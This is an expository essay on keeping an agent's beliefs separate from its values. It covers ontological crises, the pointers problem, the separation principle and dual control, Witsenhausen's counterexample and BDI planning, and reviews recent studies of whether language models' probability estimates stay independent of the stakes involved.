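*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) addresses this translation problem. An *ontology* here is an agent's model of its environment, including what it takes to exist. Suppose a designer gives an agent that knows only classical physics the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects. Its beliefs have improved, but its goal may no longer mean anything. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*.

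His method finds a function φ that translates each state of the new model into a probability distribution over states of the old one. The agent can then evaluate a new state by taking the expected value of U, the utility function for the old states, over that distribution. A second function ψ translates in the other direction.

Good translations should let each model stand in for the other. Starting from a state in the new model, the agent should be able to translate it into the old model, predict the effect of an action there, translate the result back, and get roughly what the new model predicts directly. The two models should also predict similar observations. De Blanc therefore chooses φ and ψ to make the following sum as small as possible:

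Σₓ [D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ)] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ).

The matrices T₀ˣ and T₁ˣ contain the old and new models' predictions about action x, A₀ and A₁ contain their predictions about observations, and D adds up the Kullback–Leibler divergences between matching columns. (The printed formula multiplies the observation matrices slightly differently, but this version follows his description in words.)

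He tests the method on an agent in a corridor. The agent can move left or right, can see whether it is at either end, and has the goal of standing at the right-hand end. It believes the corridor has four positions and then discovers that there are five. A search program, starting from random guesses, found several solutions, and the best of ten runs gave this translation:

| New position | Old position |
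|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

The right-hand end therefore has utility 1 in the new model and every other position has utility 0, as expected. If the agent's goal had been to stand in the old position 2, the new position 2 would have utility 1 and the middle of the corridor about 0.5. It is hard to say whether 0.5 is appropriate for the middle, because the original goal did not cover that case.

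De Blanc presents the method as a first attempt. It covers only models with finitely many states, takes too much computation for large ones, and requires the agent's sensors and actions to stay the same. It also uses only information about how states behave and what observations they produce. If two states in the old model produced the same observations and responded identically to every action, but the designer valued only one of them, the method would provide no basis for deciding which new state was the valuable one.

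### What human values refer to

A machine that tries to help a person has to translate between the person's model of the world and its own, but it cannot simply look up the person's model. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth describes this difficulty in *The Pointers Problem*. People mostly care about things they infer, such as whether their friends are happy, rather than the patterns of light that reach their eyes. These things are *latent variables*, parts of a person's model that the person never observes directly. People also want their friends to actually be happy, and merely believing it would not satisfy them.

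Those two points are hard to combine. Someone who wants ghosts to be happy wants them to really be happy, not just to believe they are. But if there are no ghosts, nothing in the world could fulfill that wish. It makes sense only within the person's model, even though the person means it to be about the world outside that model.

Wentworth imagines a machine that learns what people want by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking them to rank those worlds. People would rank a world lower if the pictures showed evidence of mass killings, but they would miss killings that the pictures left out. The machine could conclude that people want atrocities to stay out of the news. Asking people to rank the machine's actions instead would not solve the problem, because people cannot predict everything those actions would cause, and some of the actions may involve things they have no concept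 of.

Watching what people do would not be enough either. Beliefs are hard to separate from values, and choices cannot show how much someone cares about people whom none of their choices will affect.

If the machine plans with the person's model, it inherits that model's errors and may predict badly. Its own model is better, but may not contain the variables that the person's values depend on. Wentworth therefore thinks the hard part is working out which things in the world, if any, a person's latent variables refer to, rather than the values themselves.

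He doesn't think the problem is hopeless, because some concepts refer to patterns that any good model would contain. An alien studying Earth could notice that examining one tree gives it information about others, and so arrive at something like the human concept of a tree. Many values may refer to such patterns. For the others, matching one model to another may not be enough. A person who stops believing in ghosts might stop caring about the ghosts' happiness, or might come to care about honoring the memory of the dead. Which of these the machine should help with depends on what else the person values.

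## Why the parts cannot simply run in sequence

The obvious way to build an agent from beliefs, a model of effects and a ranking of outcomes is to use them in that order. The agent works out what situation it is in, predicts what each action would do, and picks the action with the best result. Separate teams could build the parts, and the agent's wishes could not bias its beliefs, because it would form its beliefs first. For one important class of problems, this design also works as well as any other.

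### Where the sequence provably works

Suppose a heating controller estimates that a room is m degrees from its target temperature, and the error in this estimate has variance v. The controller can change the temperature by u degrees. Its cost is the square of the deviation that remains, plus u² for energy. The expected cost is

(m + u)² + v + u²,

which is lowest when u = −m/2. If the room seems 4 degrees too cold, the controller should heat it by 2 degrees, however poor its thermometer is. A poor thermometer raises v, but this adds the same amount to the cost of every option. Heating doesn't change how much the controller knows, either. It knows that it added 2 degrees, so it adds 2 to its estimate, and the error stays the same.

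The *separation principle* extends this to long sequences of actions. The state x and the observation y must follow linear equations,

xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ + wₜ and yₜ = Cxₜ + zₜ,

where w and z are Gaussian (bell-curve) noise. The costs must be quadratic, and a single controller must remember all its observations and actions. The best action is then a fixed multiple of the best estimate, uₜ = Kₜx̂ₜ. As *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains, an engineer can calculate K as if the state were known. Another can design the estimator, called a Kalman filter, from the equations and the noise without knowing the costs.

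The separation theorem is harder to prove than it looks, because actions depend on observations and observations depend on earlier actions. *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux* (Georgiou and Lindquist, 2011) describes a common mistake in early proofs for continuous time. These proofs assumed that the estimation error did not depend on the controller, without ruling out that a nonlinear controller could extract extra information from the data. This difficulty does not arise in discrete time.

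The tiger problem does not meet these conditions, and an agent that acted on its best guess would open a door after one report. *Sensor Management in Multi-Stage Stochastic Control Problems with Imperfect State Information* (2025) explains that a weaker kind of separation still holds if the estimator passes on the whole belief state instead of one best estimate. The tiger agent's estimator does this. However, the policy has to account for how each action would change the agent's later beliefs.

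### Actions that change what the agent learns

In 1960 and 1961 the control theorist A. A. Feldbaum pointed out that a controller may have to both steer a system and probe it in order to steer it better later. He called this *dual control*. The heating controller only has to steer, because its actions do not affect its uncertainty.

A small change to the sensor is enough to create the second job. In *Sub-optimality of the Separation Principle for Quadratic Control from Bilinear Observations*, Sattar, Choi and colleagues (2025) keep the linear motion, Gaussian noise and quadratic costs, but let the action affect the strength of the signal. In one of their cases, the sensor works only while the controller is acting.

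To put numbers on this case, suppose a controller wants to keep a cart at position 0. Its estimate of the cart's position is 0, with a variance of 10. A push of size u moves the cart by u and produces a reading of u times the old position, plus noise with variance 1. The controller can push twice. Its cost is the sum of the squares of both pushes and of the cart's positions before, between and after them. If it makes the best second push it can, its expected cost depends on the first push as follows:

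| First push | Variance after the reading | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 30.0 |
| 0.3 | 5.3 | 27.9 |
| 0.6 | 2.2 | 27.0 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 28.0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 35.1 |

A controller that follows the separation principle does not push, because its best estimate is that the cart is already in place. Without pushing it learns nothing, so its estimate stays at 0 and it never pushes. Not pushing is worse than a small push in either direction. The best first push is about 0.6, to the left or the right, even though by the controller's estimate this moves the cart out of place.

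Sattar and colleagues also find that the standard controller does nearly as well as the best one when its preferred action is far from the one that blinds the sensor. Engineers often use the separated design where it is not optimal, and this is one reason it can still work well enough. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) describes how separation can also fail when the sensor's noise depends on the state. A robot that sees better near a lamp, for example, may have a reason to go there first.

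Probing also matters when the agent doesn't know what its controls do, since it can find out only by using them. In *Minimax optimal dual control*, Rantzer (2026) works out the best policy for one such problem, in which the controller guards against the worst case. The controller adds a random element to its actions until it has enough data, then acts as if its estimates were correct. But *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015) explains that the ideal balance between probing and steering is usually impossible to compute, because the agent must predict how its future observations will change its beliefs.

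In the cart example, only half of the separation fails. Sattar and colleagues show that the Kalman filter still gives the best possible estimate, whatever pushes the controller has made. Computing that estimate requires the pushes but not the costs that define the controller's objective, so only the controller has to be designed with the other part in mind.

### Divided information

The second failure comes from dividing the work between controllers that do not share all their information. In 1968 the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen constructed a two-step example. One robot measures a cart's position exactly and can push the cart. A second robot then estimates the cart's new position from a noisy reading. The robots share a total penalty for the push and the estimation error.

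Suppose the cart starts at a random position with mean 0 and standard deviation 5, and the noise has standard deviation 1. The penalty is 0.04u² for a push of size u, plus the square of the second robot's error. Although everything is linear, Gaussian and quadratic, the best push is not proportional to the cart's position. The best proportional rule has an expected penalty of 0.96. If the first robot instead pushes the cart to +5 when it starts on the right and to −5 when it starts on the left, the second robot can almost always tell which of the two positions the cart is in, and the expected penalty falls to about 0.40.

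The first robot's push also conveys information. *The finite-dimensional Witsenhausen counterexample* (2010) reports that strategies with several agreed positions can outperform the best linear strategy by an arbitrarily large factor, depending on the costs and the noise. The best strategy has no known formula, though Lu and Li (2026), in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, found exactly when a linear one is best.

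The problem becomes easy if the robots can communicate over a perfect, instant channel. Grover and Sahai (2010) argue in *Is Witsenhausen's counterexample a relevant toy?* that the core difficulty remains if the channel is imperfect, and that similar strategies win with other kinds of noise. *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* (2025) traces the difficulty to controllers that have different information at the same time or that lose information they once had. A single machine can have both problems if its perception software passes on only a summary and discards the rest. Its parts are then a team, and the best summary depends on how the planner will use it.

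### Goals decide which facts to represent

In all these examples, someone has already chosen the variables. Savage knew that choosing them was a problem in its own right. A real decision involves far more facts than anyone can list, so the agent has to replace the world with a "small world" containing only a few of them. Thomason points out that planning programs also have to narrow down what they consider. A program that plans a trip to the airport does not list every action it could take or every fact about the city, so it must somehow use the goal to work out which ones matter.

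In one of his examples, a man takes a bus to visit his stockbroker for the first time. He finds the building and learns that the office is on the 22nd floor. He strongly dislikes elevators and is not feeling energetic, so he reconsiders. The floor number matters to his plan only because of that dislike. If perception had to finish before he consulted his values, it would have to include the floor of every office in the city or else omit this one.

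Pollock reaches a similar conclusion by asking what a designer should want from an agent's beliefs. The agent needs *interesting* truths, meaning truths that help it decide what to do. Counting true and false beliefs is not enough, because an agent could maximize its true beliefs by believing everything, avoid false ones by believing nothing, or get a perfect ratio by believing only statements such as "it is raining or it is not". Sometimes a rough falsehood is more useful than the truth, since nobody could use quantum mechanics to work out how to cross a lawn.

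No one has a good general method for choosing the small world. Thomason suggests that organized catalogs of concepts might help, and says he has little to add.

### A plan can show that a goal costs too much

Goals also depend on plans. Thomason's main example is a vacationer who shortens a list of places to visit after pricing the trip. He argues that an agent may not know which desires to give up until it starts planning, because that is when it finds out what satisfying them would require.

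An agent cannot simply look up the cost of each goal first, because that cost can depend on what else is in the plan. Suppose a traveler with $750 values visits to Lisbon, Rome and Naples at 6, 5 and 4. A flight to Lisbon costs $300, one $400 flight serves both Rome and Naples, and each city requires $150 for a hotel. Naples costs $550 by itself but only $150 more if the traveler is already going to Rome. Fixing the goals first doesn't work either. An agent that started with its favorite would spend $450 on Lisbon and have too little left for anywhere else, even though Rome and Naples together cost $700 and are worth 9.

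The fares have changed which of the traveler's desires are worth adopting as goals, and the agent had to plan to find that out. The traveler still likes Lisbon just as much, and wanting to go there has not changed the fares.

### When deliberation has to stop

Each of these dependencies adds a loop to the agent's reasoning, and the agent has limited time to repeat it. Thomason calculates that a moderately sized menu and wine list allow more than 400,000 different meals. A diner who compared one per second would need over four and a half days.

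Michael Bratman, David Israel and Martha Pollack proposed a solution in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (1988) in which an agent's existing intentions act as a filter. The agent first checks whether a new option is compatible with those intentions, and normally deliberates only about options that are. For example, a diner who has decided on fish can ignore every dish without it.

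A filter this strict would sometimes be disastrous, so the design includes an override that lets some incompatible options through. Thomason describes a woman working in her garden who may hear the telephone or see smoke coming from her house. The smoke should certainly interrupt her, and the telephone perhaps should. The commitment strategies of BDI logics govern when an agent drops an intention, but the override must determine when the agent should consider dropping one.

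It is hard to specify when the filter should let the agent reconsider its plan. Suppose reconsidering loses the agent 2 units of utility through delay and has a one-in-ten chance of revealing an option that is better by 10 units. The expected gain is 1, which is less than the loss, so the agent should carry on, although one time in ten it will miss a much better option. A missed opportunity therefore does not prove that the filter was badly set. The agent also cannot calculate these figures for every interruption, because the filter is supposed to spare it that deliberation.

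Bratman and colleagues let the designer decide how sensitive the override should be. Thomason thinks that an agent should also abandon an intention that has become too expensive, even if it is still achievable. He suggests that the agent's record of the beliefs behind each plan also cover their effect on costs. The agent would then notice a rise in air fares, but not the smoke, because a plan to weed the garden doesn't depend on any belief about the house. Pollock (2007) proposes in *OSCAR* that an agent adopt good plans provisionally and replace them when it finds better ones, because there is always another plan to consider and the agent can never be sure it has the best. This rule covers what to do with a better plan, but not how long to look for one.

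### OSCAR: asking questions of the fact-finder

Pollock's OSCAR, the program that reasons from percepts to beliefs, is also a design for a complete agent. Its practical reasoning sends queries to its factual reasoning, which returns answers. *The Theoretical Basis*, a chapter of the program's manual, describes the sequence. OSCAR has a permanent interest in finding suitable goals. When it finds one, it queries which plans would achieve that goal. When it finds a plan worth adopting, it queries whether the preconditions of the plan's steps hold, and if they do, it acts.

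An agent cannot answer all its factual questions before it starts planning, because some arise only once it has part of a plan. For example, an agent that is planning to make a peanut butter sandwich may discover that it doesn't know where the peanut butter is. If thinking isn't enough to answer the question, the factual reasoner can create a goal to find the jar. The practical reasoner then plans a search, which may raise further questions.

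To stop these loops from going on forever, factual reasoning must have a default procedure that works without instructions. Any decision about how to investigate requires beliefs, so an agent that had to decide how to form each belief could never form its first one. Once OSCAR has some beliefs, it can override the default, just as a student can decide to answer the easy exam questions first.

OSCAR also does most of its planning inside the factual reasoner. It treats "this plan should be adopted" as if it were a belief, although the manual says that no objective fact makes it true. Plans, like beliefs, sometimes have to be withdrawn, and this approach avoids building a second reasoner that can do so. But ties between plans need different treatment. An agent should withhold judgement between equally good conflicting reports, but if it did the same with equally good plans, it would never act,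 like Buridan's ass. Pollock accepts that believing one should do something is not yet deciding to do it, so some practical step has to remain outside the factual reasoner.

How well this works in practice is uncertain. Pollock built a planner of this kind that worked, but he called it "not particularly impressive". The manual describes the practical level as not yet fully implemented.

### Can practical reasoning be divided into modules?

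Thomason is more doubtful about dividing the work. He accepts that there are probably special-purpose modules for perception, movement and some aspects of language. But he thinks it would be "perverse" to build a separate module for generating preferences, estimating probabilities or finding means to ends, because these interact too strongly. Later in the same paper, he divides deliberation into six subtasks, according to what the agent concludes:

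- goals
- plans and the subgoals within them
- preferences, after weighing trade-offs and risks
- intentions
- decisions about which plan to carry out now
- adjustments to an activity already under way

Thomason says that this also divides the agent into "subsystems", which is consistent with his rejection of modularity if a module is something that works using only its own information, as the heating controller's estimator does. A subsystem in Thomason's sense can produce one type of conclusion while consulting all the others. The part that forms goals can get a price from the planner, and the planner can look up which of two cities matters more. He also calls the division provisional and uses it mainly to show where different logics might help.

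They would conflict if a programmer treated the list as a plan for six programs, each finishing before the next begins. That design would fail at the first step in Thomason's own vacation example.

His argument that the parts interact strongly is a reason to let them exchange information often, but it does not settle how each part may use that information or show that beliefs and values should mix. His logic BDP uses desires to propose goals, then removes the desires before checking whether a plan would work. OSCAR uses the same reasoner for planning and fact-finding, but its practical side sends only questions to its factual side. Both designs protect beliefs by restricting what can count as a reason for them.

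### Choosing what to examine

An agent's values may influence which questions it asks, how long it investigates and how much detail it represents, but they should not influence what it concludes from a given body of evidence. One might worry that letting values guide the investigation will also let them influence the conclusions, since an agent could look only where it expects to find favorable evidence.

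If an agent updates by Bayes' rule with correct models, no rule about when to look or stop can raise its average belief in what it hopes is true. Suppose the agent in the tiger problem starts with a belief of 0.5 that the tiger is on the left, and hopes that it is. It listens once and stops if the report says "left", and otherwise listens once more. Half the time it stops with a belief of 0.85. Otherwise the second report either brings its belief back to 0.5 or lowers it to 0.03. Weighted by their probabilities, these final beliefs average exactly 0.5. But if the agent kept listening until it heard "left" and then forgot the other reports, it would always finish with a belief of 0.85, and the tiger would be on the right half the time.

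An agent that reasons by default has less protection against wishful thinking, because it keeps a conclusion until it finds something against it. Pollock's agents assume that a plan faces no threats until they discover one, and the search for threats has no natural end. If the agent stops searching when it likes the plan, it is in effect choosing its beliefs to suit its values. It would do better to look hardest for the mistakes that would do the most harm.

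Leaving a fact out of the small world is riskier still, because the agent then has no belief about it to correct. A robot making a peanut butter sandwich for a guest may represent the jar, the bread and the knife, but not whether the guest is allergic to nuts. It will then plan as if it were certain that the guest has no allergy, even though it has no evidence for this.

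## Do language models keep belief apart from value?

Thomason and Pollock could protect an agent's beliefs from its values because they decided what would count as a reason for a belief. Nobody makes that decision for a language model. Training adjusts a single set of weights, and the model uses the same weights whether a user asks how likely something is or what to do about it. The model doesn't store its probabilities and utilities in separate places where a designer could look them up.

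Researchers therefore look for the separation in a model's behavior or in its *activations*, the numbers its network computes while producing an answer. Philosophers dispute whether a model really has beliefs, but the tests need only a weak sense of the word. A model's belief can be a probability that it reports, or one that predicts its choices.

### Changing the stakes but not the evidence

The most direct test is to give a model the same evidence twice and change only what is at stake. Suppose a model estimates the probability that an unmarked bottle contains water, based on a description of the bottle. In one prompt someone wants to water a plant, and in the other someone wants to give a child a drink. The probability should be the same in both cases, even if the best action differs. Decision theorists call this requirement *prize independence*.

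Models choose their words partly at random, so a change in a model's estimate has to be larger than the variation between repeated answers to the same prompt. The tester also has to make sure that the stakes aren't evidence about the thing being estimated. For example, an adult who is about to give a child the bottle has probably checked it, so a model could reasonably raise its estimate in that case.

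Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, ran a mild version of this test. They asked GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout for the probability of a diagnosis, using 200 cases in each of four medical settings. A second prompt gave the same evidence but added that squared error would determine the model's score. If a model believes q and reports p, its expected squared error is

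(p − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is lowest when p = q, so the rule gives the model no reason to misreport. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek, answers to the two prompts differed about as much as repeated answers to one prompt. For Llama they differed substantially more.

Only accuracy was at stake here, so the result does not cover cases where one mistake would be much worse than another. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and others, 2026) came closer to testing such cases. It asked for probabilities in prompts that also stated the penalties for a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferred decision. Using these probabilities instead of the original ones hardly changed the preferences inferred from the models' choices, which is indirect evidence that the probabilities had not moved much. The original probabilities also did better on tests of whether they explained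 the choices, so mentioning the penalties may have made the probabilities somewhat worse.

### Do models expect what would be good?

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, looked for something closer to wishful thinking. They gave 16 models 60 scenarios and asked separately for the probability of a good outcome, such as passing an exam, and of the corresponding bad one. In percentages, their score is

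Skew = P(good) − [100 − P(bad)],

and they interpret a positive score as optimism. Fourteen models had positive scores, up to 16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash. Claude Opus 4.6 scored −5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored −7.7.

The score does not support this interpretation. It equals P(good) + P(bad) − 100, so swapping the two answers would leave it unchanged. A model that gives passing and failing 60% each scores +20, although it favors neither outcome. One that gives 80% to passing and 20% to failing scores 0, even if the student's real chances are poor. Cho and Koshiyama notice the problem with GPT-5.4-mini, which gave good outcomes an average of about 57% and bad ones about 56%.

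Their results show that many models' probabilities for an event and its opposite fail to add up to 100%. The models did not make this mistake when a scenario stated the probability, so the error arises when they have to estimate it themselves. To test for wishful thinking, one could keep the event and its wording the same and change which outcome is good, for example by saying in one prompt that the user has bet on rain and in another that the user has bet against it.

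### Motivated reasoning

*Motivated reasoning* is reasoning that aims at a conclusion the person wants to reach, whether or not it is true. In one experiment, people who expected to have to justify their party allegiance moved toward their party's position on an energy law. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) repeated this and three other political experiments with ten language models.

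The models did not reproduce the human pattern. Across the conditions of each experiment, a model's average answers never correlated strongly with people's. The highest correlation was 0.53, for GPT-4o mini in the energy experiment, and several were negative. However, this does not show that the models reason without bias. They had no party to be loyal to, and many often declined to answer. Pate and colleagues had to leave Claude 4.5 Haiku out of the comparison with people on all four policy questions because it declined too often. Most of the ten models were also small or old by the standards of late 2026.

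Assigning a model a persona gives it a loyalty it otherwise lacks. According to Pate and colleagues, Dash and colleagues (2025) found that assigning traits such as a political affiliation or gender biased models in ways similar to motivated reasoning. This result is hard to interpret because a model playing a partisan may be accurately predicting what a partisan would say. The bias would then belong to the character, and the same model might give an unbiased estimate without the persona.

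Activations can reveal influences that a model's written reasoning omits. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) added hints to multiple-choice questions. Models sometimes switched to the hinted answer and wrote a justification that never mentioned the hint. To detect this, they trained *probes*, classifiers that take a model's activations as input. A probe used before the model had written any reasoning did as well as a second language model that read all of it, and a probe used afterwards did better than the second model.

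A hint is not a desire, though, and following one is sensible if its source is likely to know the answer. Probes also have to learn from examples researchers have labeled. Yamin and colleagues point out that the labels bring in outside information, which makes it harder to treat a probe's output as the model's own belief.

### Are the preferences coherent?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as a 10% fall in global poverty and receiving a horse. They checked whether a single utility function could account for the choices. They concluded that more capable models have more coherent preferences.

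*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeats the procedure with seven newer models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, and four kinds of outcome. Utilities fitted to some of a model's choices predicted its other choices with an average accuracy of 94.4% and a minimum of 88.9%. But the paper also reports that preferred outcomes failed to work as incentives, so a model can rank outcomes consistently when asked and still not act to bring about the ones it ranks highest.

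Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, question whether language models' preferences are coherent. They vary the options slightly and look for cycles, such as preferring an improved A to A, A to B, and B to the improved A. No utility function can represent such a cycle. These cycles need not contradict the 94.4% figure. If most pairs in a test are far apart in value, a fitted ranking can predict nearly all the choices and still fail on close ones.

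Forced choices also make preferences hard to measure, because a model with no preference must still pick an option and may favor whichever is labeled "A". *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) therefore requires that swapping the labels not change how much the model favors each option.

*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) avoids the difficulty by repeating questions where neither ambiguity nor indifference could explain a contradiction. Frontier models rarely contradicted themselves, but models given extra training on a narrow task often did, so experiments on such models may be a poor guide to the ones people use. Passing this test does not rule out cycles, since a model could give the same incoherent set of answers every time.

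### Do choices follow from beliefs and preferences?

A complementary test elicits a probability in one conversation and a choice in another, then calculates which choice would be best given the probability and the preferences. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, ran this test on seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models estimated the probabilities of future events on a forecasting site and then bet on them with an imaginary $100. A model whose probability for an event was higher than the market's should have bet on it.

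No model bet in the right direction more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models were wrong more often than not. Poor arithmetic does not explain this, since GPT-4o and both Gemini models bet perfectly on a fair coin. The betting prompt showed the market odds, and the belief prompt did not. Those odds are evidence, because they came from at least 100 forecasters, but a model that moved its estimate partway toward them would only shrink its bet, not reverse it. However, the betting prompt also told the model to form its own estimate, so a model may have bet on a new belief instead of the one it had reported earlier.

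Pal and colleagues also tested how models update their beliefs. They gave each model part of a patient's record, asked whether the patient had diabetes, and then revealed the rest. They compared the model's final probability with the one Bayes' rule implied given its other answers. The typical gap ranged from about 24 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B to about 50 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Every model except GPT-4o predicted the diagnosis worse after seeing the rest of the record. The researchers inferred these beliefs from the probability of a one-letter answer, so the models could not write out their reasoning.

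In their second paper, Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout without assuming any particular preferences. They asked for a probability and a decision about each patient, then looked for the penalties for errors and deferral that best explained the decisions. If the penalty for a missed illness is four times that for a false alarm, for example, a model that has to choose should diagnose illness when it puts the probability of illness above 0.2. The models could also defer the decision, for a penalty. The table gives the percentage of decisions that were best given the model's probabilities and three sets of penalties.

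| Model | Costs the model said it used | Costs inferred from its decisions | Inferred costs, with its own probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2 | 82.2 | 86.9 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0 | 74.6 | 100.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2 | 73.1 | 94.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8 | 61.3 | 85.0 |

The models described their own preferences badly. The comparison unfairly favors the inferred costs, because the method selects them to fit the decisions. Some models also deferred almost every time, which is easy to fit by setting a low cost for deferral.

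Putting a probability in the prompt unexpectedly changed what looked like the models' values, not only their beliefs. If it had changed only their beliefs, Yamin and colleagues should have been able to hold the inferred costs fixed and still predict how much a correct probability would improve decisions. Those predictions had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual improvements, compared with 0.75 when they let the costs change too. With the probability in the prompt, the models acted as if deferring had a higher cost.

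As with the two cooks, some of the apparent change in values may be a change in the belief the model was acting on. If a model acted on odds of illness twice as high as those it reported, the method would record it as giving twice as much weight to missing an illness.

### Results from more capable models

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, reduce this ambiguity by stating the payoffs. They tested nine models on screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case they asked 16 questions, three about probability and 13 about what to do. They then tried to explain all the answers with a single hidden number z, the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision, their formula is

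log-odds of acting = α + β × log-odds of z,

with β above zero, so a stronger belief always makes the action more likely.

For the most capable models, beliefs inferred from some answers put 80% to 95% of comparable pairs of other answers in the right order. Weaker models did much worse. Using two hidden numbers instead of one did not detectably improve the results. For the best models, a single reported probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

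Twelve of the decisions test whether models handle the stakes correctly by presenting four sets of payoffs in three equivalent ways. A bet that wins 2 or loses 1 is worth taking when the probability of winning is above one third. The same threshold applies if a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm, or if the instruction is simply to act above 33.3%. Weaker models often required a higher probability when the decision was a bet. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model in the study, came closest to the correct thresholds and was little affected by the wording.

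This is the best evidence here that a recent model can keep the stakes out of its estimates. If higher stakes had shifted Terra's beliefs, its thresholds should have missed their targets, unless it also misapplied the payoffs by just enough to hide the shift. But the evidence covers only single yes-or-no decisions, and Terra is no longer among the newest models. More capable models did better, which is a reason to expect the same of Terra's successors, but Smolin and Wilder did not test them.

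They also found that a model's stated belief can vary with the reasoning it writes beforehand. In Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, differences in that reasoning accounted for about half the variation in reported probabilities for the same case. Comparing a belief from one conversation with a bet from another, as Pal and colleagues did, therefore counts some ordinary variation as inconsistency.

### Leaving the decision to another program

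A designer can also enforce the separation outside the model, using a hybrid system in which the language model supplies a probability and an ordinary program chooses the action based on explicit values for the outcomes. The prompt can omit those values, although the model may still infer the stakes from the case itself.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, provide a way to measure how much a hybrid would gain. They divide a model's avoidable loss into two parts. *Belief loss* is the loss from taking the action that would be best if the model's reported probability were correct. The *optimization residual* is the further loss from the action the model actually chose. A hybrid removes only the residual.

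Suppose a patient has a 30% chance of an illness, missing it does 4 units of harm, and treating a healthy patient does 1. Treating has an expected harm of 0.7 and not treating has 1.2, so treating is better. With these harms, treating is better whenever the chance of illness is above 20%.

| Model's report | Model's choice | Belief loss | Residual | Better decision-maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | do not treat | 0 | 0.5 | the program |
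| 10% | do not treat | 0.5 | 0 | equally bad |
| 10% | treat | 0.5 | −0.5 | the model |

Sun and colleagues tested recent models on artificial problems with known probabilities. On the simplest problems, GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning had no avoidable losses, and neither did Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.6 with high reasoning, so a hybrid could not improve on them. On harder problems, their losses came mainly from wrong beliefs, which a separate program would also have to use. Part of this loss may come from the benchmark, because the prompts did not say how the evidence determined the probability, and the loss fell when the researchers scored the answers by a different rule.

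A hybrid would help GPT-5.5 much more when it answers without reasoning. Without reasoning, it had large residuals even on the simplest problems. Even when the prompt stated the probability, it chose the best action only 87% to 90% of the time, whereas a short program would calculate the best action correctly every time.

The probability that a model reports may also leave out information the model has. In their first paper, Yamin and colleagues used the models' reported probabilities to predict whether patients were ill. Adding the models' decisions reduced the squared error of these predictions by an average of about 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 15% for Llama 4 Scout. A hybrid that used only the probability would lose this information. But decisions also leave out information. *UtilityBench* (2026) compares models' yes-or-no actions with their stated confidence on tasks where some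 errors are worse than others, and the confidence ranked the answers better in every comparison.

A language model can also supply the options or predicted effects that a planner uses, as in the block-moving experiments by Khetarpal and colleagues. Their planner needed more steps with the language model's list of workable actions than with a correct list. Its goal was the same in both cases, so the extra steps came from the information it received.

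Training affects how useful a model is in such a system. Sun and colleagues found that rewarding a model for good decisions improved its decisions without a corresponding improvement in its reported probabilities, perhaps because it learned to choose actions directly from the evidence. Rewarding accurate probabilities improved the probabilities but not necessarily the decisions. Rewarding both improved both, although the gains depended on asking for answers in the format used in training.
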